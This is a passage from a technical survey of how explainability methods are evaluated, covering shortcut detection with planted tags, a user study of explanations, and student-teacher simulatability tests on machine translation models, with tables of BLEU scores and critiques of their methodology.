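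The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was visible, but they couldn't do so on images without one, which may be the only images an unsuspecting user inspects. Similarly, an explanation of a review without "zork" would not reveal how the toy model responds to that planted word, because the word would have no score. The methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

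False alarms were also common. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. Shared blank areas also raise SSIM, so these numbers may exaggerate how much the heatmaps highlighted the tag.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median answers were:

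| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad may have raised some doubts, but the typical user who saw it stayed neutral about a defective model even after a warning. Only users who were both warned and shown concept scores, which can identify the shortcut by name, tended to reject the model.

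*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, which can show that the explanations contain a trace of it. But someone inspecting a single model usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

### A model as the reader

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers let another model make the predictions. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model studies examples of a classifier's outputs and then predicts its outputs on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can predict the outputs without using the explanations. For example, a language model that can judge film reviews itself will often match a review classifier without using any scores. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through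 a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), the predictor is instead a second model with the same architecture as the one being explained, trained on inputs supplemented with their explanations.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, applied a similar idea to transformers that translate into English. The teacher was Marian-MT, a trained model, and the student was an untrained model of the same design. For each sentence, an attribution method produced a map with a score for every pair of source and translated tokens. During both training and testing, the student received this map with the source sentence and had to reproduce the teacher's translation. In the most successful version, the student's encoder, which reads the source sentence, multiplied its attention scores by the map before the softmax.

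The table shows how closely the student matched the teacher in BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from 0 to 100.

| Map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Saliency | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
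| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Input × gradient | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

Attention and value zeroing helped the student most, while input × gradient was among the least helpful. In a related experiment with human translations as the target, random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, so the student needed meaningful maps to improve.

However, the ranking may partly reflect how the student used the maps. Attention and value zeroing both describe how tokens mix inside attention layers, which is where the student received the scores. Their advantage disappeared when Nourbakhsh and colleagues moved the maps to the student's cross-attention, which links the translation to the source. With French and human translations as the target, multiplying by Integrated Gradients maps raised BLEU by 4.7 points, while attention maps lowered it by 7.2. Most maps lowered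 BLEU in cross-attention, possibly because they no longer fitted once the student chose a different word. This ranking therefore isn't reliable either.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained another transformer to reproduce each method's maps. The better this transformer recovered the three highest-scoring source tokens for each translated token, the more that method's maps had helped the student. The correlations were about 0.88 to 0.97 for maps based on human translations. They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate. A map could therefore help the student more because a transformer can reproduce it easily, even if another map describes the teacher more faithfully.

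The way the study computed its scores may have further disadvantaged the gradient methods. It averaged attention and value zeroing over layers but took most gradient scores from the first layer. Gradient × activation, which applies the input × gradient formula at the encoder's last layer, did better in all three languages. The study also discarded the sign of the gradient scores by taking the length of each token's vector of scores instead of the sum.

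Each map also contains information about the answer, because the attribution method computes the map from the finished translation. The map has a column for every translated token, so it can reveal the translation's length and which source words each token came from. Colin and colleagues withheld heatmaps during their tests to prevent this kind of leak. Giving the student maps only during training would better test whether it learns from them how the teacher translates.
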